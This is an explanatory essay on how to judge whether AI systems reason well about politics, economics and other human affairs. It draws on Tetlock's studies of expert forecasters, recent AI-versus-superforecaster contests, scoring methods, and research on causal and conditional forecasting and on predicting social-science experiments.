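# Can AI systems reason well about human affairs, and how could we tell?

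## What would count as insight into human affairs, and how does it differ from sounding convincing?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a vast amount of human writing, such as news, textbooks, court judgments and forum arguments. They then train it further on ratings of its answers, so that it more often gives the kinds of answers raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, they can also reward it for reaching a result that a computer can check. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models like this.

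People now ask AI systems about human affairs: politics, economics, law, history, institutions and personal decisions, where outcomes depend on what people do. The replies are orderly and confident, and some readers think they show more understanding than any human expert has. Those readers could be right. But it is easy to confuse evidence that an analysis impresses people with evidence that it is correct, which is much harder to collect.

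### Four properties of an answer

An answer is fluent if it is well formed, easy to follow and sounds like someone who knows the subject. It is persuasive if it moves readers towards its conclusion. Reliability describes a source more than a single answer. A source is reliable on some kind of question if it usually gets such questions right and is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An answer is insightful if it is true, important and new to the reader.

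A reader can judge fluency from the text alone, and an experimenter can measure persuasion in an afternoon by asking people what they think before and after reading. Measuring reliability takes much longer because the tester needs many answers from the source and a ground truth for each, meaning a correct answer established independently of that source.

Insight requires all of that, plus judging what is important and new. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary on AI in science, argues that this judgement is the hard part. Anyone can produce a correct new finding by chaining a few known facts together, but finding an interesting one is hard, and researchers decide what is interesting partly by taste and fashion. Political analysts are unlikely to agree on what is interesting if physicists and mathematicians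 cannot.

Novelty also depends on the reader. A competent summary of the scholarship on coalition governments may surprise a newcomer but be familiar to a specialist, so a reader's feeling of having learned something is weak evidence that the model knows more than the specialist does. A false claim is in fact more likely than a true one to be new to the reader. Reliable answers can also be uninformative. For example, it is nearly always correct to predict that the government will probably still be in office next month.

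### What "superhuman" means

"Superhuman" here means better than the best human experts, not just better than an average person or a typical professional. David Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* explains why the word has a clear meaning in chess. Around 1970, when chess programs were still weak, grandmasters could have judged the programs' strength accurately by grading their moves. By the late 1990s that method would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters favoured were no longer always the moves that won. Programs can still be ranked without human judgment, by having them play one another.

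Political judgement can't be tested by playing a match, as chess can. If a professor of politics and a model disagree about why a peace agreement collapsed, they can't play a game to settle who understood it better. The usual recourse is to ask other experts, which is like having a grandmaster mark the moves. In Manheim's medical version of the problem, a system that detects a cancer no radiologist can see will be marked wrong against the radiologists' labels, and that mark will stand unless somebody checks whether the patient falls ill a year later. A model with better political judgement than every living expert would sometimes contradict them all, but so would a model with bad judgement, and the experts grading them may be unable to tell which is which. The closest thing politics has to a chess match is the forecasting contest, in which people and models assign probabilities to the same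 future events.

### Why human affairs resist checking

The most obvious obstacle is delay, because a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years to produce results, as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes in its review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has tested expert forecasters since the 1980s, asked some of them about nuclear proliferation and national borders over the next 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) recounts that he and his co-authors could finish scoring the answers only after 2022. Open Philanthropy also notes that a statistic a government agency measures well today may have no trustworthy source when the forecast comes due.

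Chance is as big a problem. In December 2010 Tunisian police confiscated the cart and scales of Mohamed Bouazizi, a fruit seller. He set himself on fire, protests spread, and within a month the president had fled. Tetlock and Gardner point out in *Superforecasting* that an analyst could have called Tunisia a powder keg in any year for decades before that. The description would have been accurate every time, but nobody could have used it to predict when the government would fall. Chance makes forecasts hard to score as well as hard to make. An analyst who gave the president's fall a 5 per cent chance that winter may have judged the odds well, and a single outcome cannot show whether they did.

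History also happens only once, so when growth follows a tax cut, nobody can observe the same country in the same year without the cut. Forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed use this to defend themselves. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two standard defences, that the predicted event almost happened or that it will still happen. Vague wording also protects forecasters, since "might happen" can mean a probability of 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

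People also read predictions and act on them. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives the example of an Egyptian deciding whether to join a protest. She is safe if the crowd is large, but its size depends on thousands of others making the same guess about one another. In a reply, the economist John Cochrane adds the example of a bank run, which would happen today if everyone knew it was coming tomorrow. A good forecast can therefore look wrong because people acted on it. If a president believes a warning about a coup and arrests the plotters, the warning looks like a false alarm.

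Finally, people's values affect how they judge evidence. Tetlock's essay *Experts All the Way Down*, in The National Interest, discusses an American dispute over a test that its inventors say measures unconscious racial prejudice. He writes that liberals find the evidence for the test more convincing than conservatives do. He suggests that both sides imagine researchers using the same methods to detect hidden anti-Americanism among American Muslims, and then notice whether their standards of proof change. Readers judge a model's analysis in the same way, so they may find it wise only because it fits their values.

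### A memo on sanctions

Suppose an official asks a language model whether sanctions would bring down a hostile government, and receives four well-organised pages answering yes. The case is invented. Four sentences carry the memo:

- "Oil provides 60 per cent of the state's revenue."
- "Losing that revenue will turn the army against the ruling party, because the party buys the army's loyalty."
- "If the allies impose an oil embargo, the government will fall within two years."
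- "The allies should impose the embargo now."

The oil figure is a factual claim that the official can check this afternoon against budget documents and trade data. Those sources may be unreliable, since a government under pressure has reasons to publish false accounts, but there is a true figure and a diligent person can get close to it.

The sentence about the army is a causal claim, so it can't be settled by waiting for a date to pass. Researchers can compare past embargoes, but governments do not choose their targets at random. If they tend to sanction regimes that already look unstable, a string of collapses after sanctions proves little about what the sanctions did. Cochrane illustrates this problem in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock. Certain patterns in interest rates are a good signal of a coming recession, but that does not mean a government could prevent the recession by changing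 the pattern. The official can at least watch for the intermediate steps, such as unpaid officers and defections. If none appear and the government falls anyway because the president has a stroke, the memo will have predicted the outcome correctly but for the wrong reason.

The two-year prediction is a forecast that time can check, provided its terms are made precise first. The official has to decide before the event whether, for example, a palace coup that leaves the party in power counts as a fall, since afterwards everyone will have a preferred interpretation. The forecast also needs a probability. If the model says there is a 70 per cent chance that the government will fall, the government's survival would not refute that number. Checking it would require a long record of forecasts made at 70 per cent, to see whether about seven in ten came true. And if the allies never impose the embargo,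 the forecast can't be tested.

The recommendation would not follow even if all the memo's earlier claims were true. It also depends on how much civilian hardship the official will accept for a change of government, who is likely to take over, and what else the allies could do with the same effort. Facts are relevant to all three, and a critic can ask whether the memo omits an obvious alternative, but nobody will be able to learn from later events how much weight to give a winter of hunger.

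So the more important claims tend to be harder to check. An official who verifies the oil figure has learned that the model gets oil figures right. That check doesn't support the sentence about the army, though it would be natural to trust that sentence more because of it.

### How accurate the human experts were

Any claim that models outdo human experts requires a measurement of how well the experts do. The best-known is in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005; new edition 2017). Over two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. According to Jason Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question offered three possible outcomes, for example economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25, or above 3.25, and the expert divided ten points among them by likelihood.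 Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert Political Judgment*, put the total at 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Tetlock has elsewhere given figures of 28,000 to 29,000. The larger figure probably counts each question's three ratings separately.

Tetlock set the experts' scores beside several rivals:

| Rival | How the experts did against it |
|---|---|
| Equal odds on all three outcomes (the "dart-throwing chimpanzee") | Barely better |
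| Well-informed people from outside the field | About the same |
| Berkeley undergraduates | Much better |
| A rule that predicts more of the same | Slightly worse |
| Formal statistical models | Far worse |

The experts were also overconfident. In the interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90 per cent sure of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time.

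The chimpanzee comparison became famous, and Tetlock has since complained about how people use it. The averages hide differences between short-range and long-range forecasts. Tetlock and Gardner report that experts beat chance most easily on questions one year out, and that their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), objected that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would think dumb, which are the ones they would have got right. This fairly explains why the experts came so close to guessing, but it is less of an excuse for losing to a rule that predicts no change, since the rule was tested on the same questions. Lack of effort may be a better excuse. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues concede that the participants were anonymous and had no public contest to win, and later tournaments that did keep public score found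 amateurs who forecast far better. Expertise also helped on some questions. In the long-range study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting border changes.

Tetlock's average expert is a low standard for judging AI, since a one-line rule did better. Beating that expert doesn't show that a model is superhuman, because the comparison that matters is with the best human forecasters.

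The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called those who explain the world through one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who draw on many ideas and qualify their claims as they go "foxes". Foxes forecast better and learned more from surprises. By Collins's account, they shifted their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs.

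Hedgehogs got more attention. In a passage of the book that Stafforini's website reproduces, Tetlock reports that experts who tended to reason "on the one hand, on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). In the interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he says that the confident storytellers the media seek out are, on average, worse forecasters. He imagines a producer choosing a guest who is sure that Saudi Arabia faces a fundamentalist coup over one who thinks that things will probably stay as they are.

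These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in prominence, and Tetlock thinks the influence runs both ways, since overconfident people also seek media attention. He did not measure persuasiveness directly, and prominence is only a rough proxy for it. Still, the result shows that well before people could consult chatbots, the experts with the largest audiences were not the ones with the best records.

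One of Tetlock's side experiments suggests that a good story can mislead even careful people. Around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, he asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the possibilities into detailed scenarios, with particular election results, referendum outcomes and economic downturns, and asked for the probability of each. Each added detail should make a scenario less likely, but Collins reports that the totals rose to an average of 1.58, and to 2.09 among the foxes. When the foxes reduced their numbers to add up to 1 again, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

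## How well do language models forecast political, economic and social events?

Tetlock could catch the foxes' mistake because he had made them give numbers, which can be checked for consistency. Researchers can ask language models for numbers too. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, so a good way to test either is to ask about something nobody knows yet. This is the only test of judgement about human affairs in which the model can't have read the answer during training and the answer doesn't depend on whether a reader liked the argument.

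The events used to test a model have to be in the future. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting competition website, warns in a review of its own research against the quicker method of asking about past events and telling the model to ignore whatever came later. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or its searches may turn up an article written after the event. Most early claims that a model had equalled the best human forecasters relied on tests on past events.

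### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. The forecaster gives each event a probability p between 0 and 1. The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a government will survive a confidence vote, 30 per cent that a central bank will raise interest rates and 60 per cent that two countries will sign a treaty by June. The government survives, the bank leaves rates alone and the countries don't sign. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.163. Someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25.

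Because the score squares the errors, forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, reporting 70 per cent gives an expected score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Reporting 100 per cent would raise it to 0.30, and reporting 50 per cent would raise it to 0.25.

A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Anyone can get a nearly perfect score, close to zero, by predicting that the sun will rise. Contests therefore compare forecasters on the same questions or adjust their scores for difficulty, which is less reliable.

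### How a forecasting system works

The best AI forecasters are programs that take one or more language models through a research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the process used by Cassi, a company whose system has led one of the main contests. A model first breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. For the treaty question, the smaller ones might include whether the negotiators have agreed a text and whether a parliament has to vote. The system then collects news and other documents and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models each estimate the probability, and a further model reads their reasoning and produces the final number.

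*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the investment firm Bridgewater, tests which of these steps matter. It reports that a single run is unstable, because the model may miss a key article or start from the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind happen). Averaging many runs helps a great deal. When a model read all the estimates and chose a final one, it did worse than a plain average because it gave outliers too much weight. The researchers got better results when they gave this supervising model the narrower job of finding where the runs differed and searching for facts that would settle the differences.

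The researchers also found that models give forecasts too close to 50 per cent. A model might give a probability of 60 per cent when the evidence justifies 85. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings causes this, and they correct it with a formula that pushes forecasts away from 50 per cent. A simple version squares the odds, so a forecast of 60 per cent, or odds of 3 to 2, becomes odds of 9 to 4, or 69 per cent.

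Metaculus runs simpler bots (forecasting programs) for comparison. In its published instructions for them, Metaculus tells the model to work out how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how events could lead to a yes or a no. It also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly. Metaculus estimates that a good research process adds as much accuracy as about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

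Much of the systems' advantage comes from thoroughness. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but has since changed his mind. He now works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he recalls that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one contest, and followed Vatican newsletters to track the pope's travels for another question. He still thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but says people often substitute judgement for analysis they have no time to do.

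### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Half the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from forecasting sites and prediction markets. People bet on events in a prediction market, so the price of a bet can serve as a probability.

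The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events. Dataset questions favour machines because they reward looking up many past figures.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity, with Cassi's in front. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, which means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute found no clear difference between these systems and the superforecasters,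 but this does not prove that they are equally accurate.

ForecastBench now converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which constant answers of 50 per cent score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In October 2026 Harford gave these figures:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 |

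Harford observes that every forecaster in the table is closer to guessing than to omniscience. A forecaster would score 68.9 on the index by giving a probability of 68.9 per cent to each of a list of events that all then happened.

The human figure dates from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. The AI systems have been answering different questions since then. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but says the comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In October it was still gathering human forecasts, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

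### Bots against professionals

Metaculus's testing programme, FutureEval, avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving people and bots the same questions in the same week. In the spring 2026 contest, ten professionals chosen for their records on the site answered 99 questions. They had three days for each and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last ninety minutes and could not see what the professionals had said. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on about 200 questions that did not count in the match. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

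One question was whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Others were about petrol prices, Tesla's deliveries and global temperatures, so the contest covered more than politics and economics.

The score compares the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the bots' probability for the actual outcome and h is the professionals'. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 60 per cent and the bots gave it 49 per cent, the bots would score about −20.

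| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots did not start gaining on the professional forecasters until mid-2025, but by spring 2026 they had almost caught up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the summer contest was nearly a draw (p = 0.935). However, the interval around the difference is wide, so either team could be several points better than the other. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance.

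The best individual professionals still have an edge. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A typical bot is also much weaker than the selected ones. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, the team scored −12.08. So the finding of near-equality applies to the best systems and may not apply to an ordinary chatbot asked about sanctions.

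The Metaculus Cup is an open competition with about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that people came first and second in the spring Cup and Preseen's bot came third. At that point, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup.

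Interim standings published by de Neufville show that a bot called laertes led the Cup on 20 August with 661 points, ahead of the best human on 621, and that bots held five of the top ten places. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) named the Cup as a contest in which AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans. With only fifty questions, though, luck can affect the rankings a lot. Only two of the ten highest-placed people in spring were in the top ten when Alexander checked the summer table in July.

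### Did the superforecasters get a fair race?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, published a week after the ForecastBench announcement, it objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human performance measured once, in July 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, debating and revising their forecasts, and research from Tetlock's tournaments found that teams do better than individuals.

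An earlier critique, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that the participants had many questions and very little time. About eight people forecast each question, whereas the company normally uses at least 16. The critique also criticizes ForecastBench for asking only yes-or-no questions, since the company's clients often need a range of possible outcomes.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes its main point about the age of the baseline. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the comparison was unfair to the models, because it set a single model against the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. That criticism was fair for the 2025 results, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several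 models.

The Metaculus contests answer more of these objections. The professionals forecast the same new questions as the bots, had days to do it and could confer, and some questions required numerical forecasts. In July Good Judgment cited these contests to support its position because the professionals had always won "by a large margin", which was true of the results then available. In September *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published by Metaculus, reported that this large margin had disappeared in the spring contest.

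Good Judgment's complaint about the choice of questions is harder to answer. One of ForecastBench's market questions asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company says its clients bring it unfamiliar political situations with little data. The Metaculus questions are closer to that, but they also resolve within months, and someone has already worded them precisely. Success on them doesn't show how well the same systems would answer questions about causes, policies or the distant future.

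### Did anyone beat the market?

Another objection, which applies to people as well as machines, is that entrants can normally see the current market price before they answer ForecastBench's market questions. An entrant could copy that price and get a respectable score. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted in August, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting the market price unchanged would have earned 70.93 on the index for market questions. Of 527 entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price by more than luck would explain. After a correction for the number of entrants, none did reliably better than the price.

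The correction is necessary because, among hundreds of entrants, a few will beat the price by chance. Dominus estimates that 90 of the entrants might have had no real advantage or disadvantage. Luck alone would make about two of those look like winners, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast, which scored 5.67 and 4.67 points above the copier.

Dominus thinks it fair to look at these two without the correction, because they were already central to the July dispute and his search had not picked them out. Their uncorrected p-values were 0.004 and 0.017, which is decent evidence that both added information beyond the price but little reason to prefer one to the other. The superforecasters had seen the price too, and one wrote that 36 per cent seemed about right.

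Weaker models did much better when they were given the market price. The basic models that the institute ran itself scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50 per cent every time, and 68.1 with it, which is still below the score for simply copying the price. These models had no access to news, so the comparison understates what a full forecasting system could do without the price. Even so, a high score on market questions is much weaker evidence of independent judgement than it appears to be. An official asking about an obscure embargo will often have no market price to start from.

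Some systems' forecasts seem to contain information that market prices lack. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, where prices are hard to beat. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the prices, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. Copying the prices could not have produced that improvement. The test used past events, and the researchers took steps to keep later information from leaking into the forecasts.

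Good Judgment also reports that, in a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and that the system's explanations mentioned heavy reliance on market prices. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they were certain of a rate cut that did happen, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. But when an event happens, the Brier score for a forecast of 92 per cent is only 0.0064 worse than for a forecast of 100 per cent, so this success makes very little difference in a comparison of accuracy.

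### How many questions would separate two good forecasters?

Differences that small can only be detected over many questions. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is truly better than another's by 0.01 on average. On any one question, the difference may be much larger and may favour the worse forecaster. If the better forecaster says 80 per cent and the other says 70, the better forecaster's score is 0.05 better when the event happens and 0.15 worse when it doesn't.

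Let the standard deviation of these differences, a measure of their spread, be 0.15. Both this figure and the 0.01 are illustrative. After n questions, the uncertainty in the average difference (its standard error) is 0.15/√n. Researchers usually require a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors before they rule out luck, so:

0.01 ≥ 1.96 × 0.15/√n

n ≥ (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 865

The contest needs nearly 900 resolved questions. Even then, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of passing the test, because random variation will put the measured difference below 0.01 as often as above it. A four-in-five chance would require nearly 1,800 questions.

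Under the same assumptions, a contest with 99 questions, like the Metaculus match in spring, could detect only differences of about 0.03 or more, and the Cup, with fifty questions, only differences of about 0.04 or more. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a main tournament that repeats every four months. At about a hundred shared questions per tournament, collecting 865 would take nearly three years, and developers would have replaced the models several times by then. ForecastBench has thousands of resolved questions for AI systems, but Dominus counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters.

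The number of questions needed also depends on the questions and the forecasters. Ten questions about the same election provide less information than ten about unrelated events, so more are needed when the questions are related. Two forecasters who both start from the market price will usually give similar answers, so the differences between their scores vary less and fewer questions are needed.

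### Will AI go far beyond the best people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI won't forecast political events much better than trained people do. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they argue that AI can far surpass people only at tasks where human limitations matter a great deal, as they do in chess. Political events involve so much chance that even a perfect forecaster would make large errors. If an event truly has a 30 per cent chance of happening, nobody can expect a better Brier score than 0.21 on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained people are already close to the best accuracy possible.

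They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

As of December 2026, the best AI systems have caught up with teams of trained people at forecasting, but no contest has shown them clearly ahead. The recent Metaculus scores are consistent both with progress levelling off near a limit and with the systems passing through the human level as they continue to improve. Two contests with overlapping intervals aren't enough to tell which is happening. The human level may also be changing, since de Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI for research.

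Alexander, who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, says he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. In July he expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. This timetable is realistic if AI systems gain a large advantage, since one of 0.03 could be detected in a single season. If the advantage is nearer 0.01, two years of Metaculus contests would probably not be enough to detect it, and people could still disagree about whether it was "meaningful". A proper test would also have to score political questions separately from those about petrol prices and the weather.

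## Does success at short forecasts carry over to causes, policies and the long run?

AI systems have matched top forecasters in contests where most questions are about whether something will happen within the next few months. But an official considering an embargo needs to know what it would change. De Neufville sees this gap as a problem with forecasting in general, because decision makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely, and they can't learn that from the probability of a single event.

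We have some reason to expect uneven results when the questions change. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several families of language models on events after their training data ended. It found that their performance varied a great deal with what the researchers asked and how they asked it.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

Alexander uses an American election to distinguish three kinds of forecast. A plain forecast gives the probability that the Democrats will win. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a bad economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. A causal forecast estimates how much a Democratic victory would itself change the economy. People easily mistake a conditional forecast for a causal one. For example, voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may then stay bad whoever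 wins.

The mistake can be large. Suppose the economy before the election is equally likely to be weak or healthy, and the election result has no effect on what happens afterwards.

| Economy before the election | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a recession next year, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 50% |
| Healthy | 30% | 10% |

The Democrats have a 55 per cent chance of winning overall, made up of 40 points from the weak economy and 15 from the healthy one. The conditional forecasts are:

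Recession if the Democrats win = (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.10) / 0.55 = 39 per cent

Recession if they lose = (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.10) / 0.45 = 19 per cent

Both forecasts are correct. The Democrats have no effect on the risk of a recession, although the two forecasts together make a Democratic victory appear to double it. To see that there is no effect, the forecaster has to compare victories and defeats that start from the same economy.

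The same mistake can lead to bad advice. Astral Codex Ten imagines the Democrats asking whether to nominate Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for president. A forecaster might give Ocasio-Cortez a 90 per cent chance of winning if nominated and Newsom 50 per cent, reasoning that the party would choose a socialist only in an economic crisis, when voters would be blaming the government anyway. Yet Newsom could still be the stronger candidate whether or not there was a crisis.

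Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is in effect a combination of many conditional ones. A forecaster can add other variables, such as whether the country is at war, and see whether the economy still does worse when only the winner changes. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company trying something similar but of no studies of how well it works.

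The method gives the right answer only if the list includes everything that influences both the vote and the economy. Nobody can be sure that it does, and more computing can't fix that. The list must also leave out anything the election changes. A forecaster who holds taxes constant while changing the winner will miss any effect the winner has on the economy through taxes.

AI systems have struggled even with conditional forecasts. According to Alexander's article of November 2026, the institute tested models about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. The models seemed to misunderstand the conditional questions. The researchers expect gradual improvement and think AI is still worse at this than top superforecasters, though they wouldn't guess how it compares with an average smart person. Alexander gives no scores, and AI forecasting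 has improved a lot since that test. The institute is preparing a better one, with results due in a few months.

The companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts. FutureSearch added a causal version after Alexander sent the company a draft of his July post.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. Many can't be scored at all because their condition is never met. Separating two good forecasters takes many hundreds of ordinary questions, so a contest with conditional questions needs even more. A causal forecast can't be checked directly, because it compares two outcomes and at most one of them will happen.

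### Replaying history in a game

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to address this with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. As Alexander describes the plan, researchers can save a game, run it many times from the same point and count how often each outcome occurs. They can then change only one thing in the saved game, such as a country's form of government, and run it many times again. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the change must have caused the difference.

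The researchers would then have the correct answers to plain, conditional and causal questions about the same game, and could measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from one kind of question to another. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but sees no obvious reason why this loss would be different there.

One possible reason is that a programmer wrote the rules of Freeciv and a model can learn them, whereas nobody has a complete list of what influences an economy. The test would be most informative if the models failed it, since a model that confuses conditional with causal questions in a simple game will probably confuse them elsewhere. A model that passed would have shown it understands the difference, but it might still know little about how an embargo affects an army's loyalty.

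### Predicting the results of experiments

Randomised experiments give social scientists another source of ground truth about causes. Researchers randomly assign people to see different versions of a message, so the groups differ on average only in what they saw. Any difference in their answers larger than chance would explain is an effect of the message.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict such effects. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The published version covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how a representative range of Americans would respond to each version of the material, then compared the simulated answers between versions, as the original researchers had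 done with the real ones.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. In an earlier working paper, the correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. In the published version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. This is some of the best evidence that language models can predict what causes what in human behaviour.

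But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, which a high correlation can hide. If three leaflets shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is twice the true value. A campaign could rely on those predictions to choose between the leaflets, but they would mislead it when deciding whether any leaflet was worth printing.

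The correlations were weaker in a second archive of 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments at once, which covered 606 effects. Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as GPT-4 there, so the task may be harder. The researchers also got high correlations on the main archive from open-weight models, which anyone can download. GPT-4 is now several generations old and newer models may well do better, but it would be rash to assume they no longer exaggerate.

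Other evidence on simulated people is less encouraging. Van Loon and Kanopka's *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) says that evaluations of the practice suggest it "can sometimes approximate human behavior but is unreliable". This may be compatible with the results from GPT-4. If simulated Americans are ten points too favourable to a policy in both groups of an experiment, the error disappears when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's, but it would remain in an ordinary opinion poll.

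Van Loon and Kanopka propose using a model's predictions to supplement answers from real people. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 people in one group of an experiment but can afford to question only 200, whom she picks at random. The model predicts that 60 per cent of the whole group will agree with a statement. It predicts 61 per cent for the 200, but only 52 per cent of them agree. The model was nine points too high for these 200, so in the simplest form of the method she lowers the estimate for the whole group from 60 to 51 per cent. She does the same for the other group and compares the two. A bad model makes her result less precise but does not bias it, because the real answers correct the model's average error.

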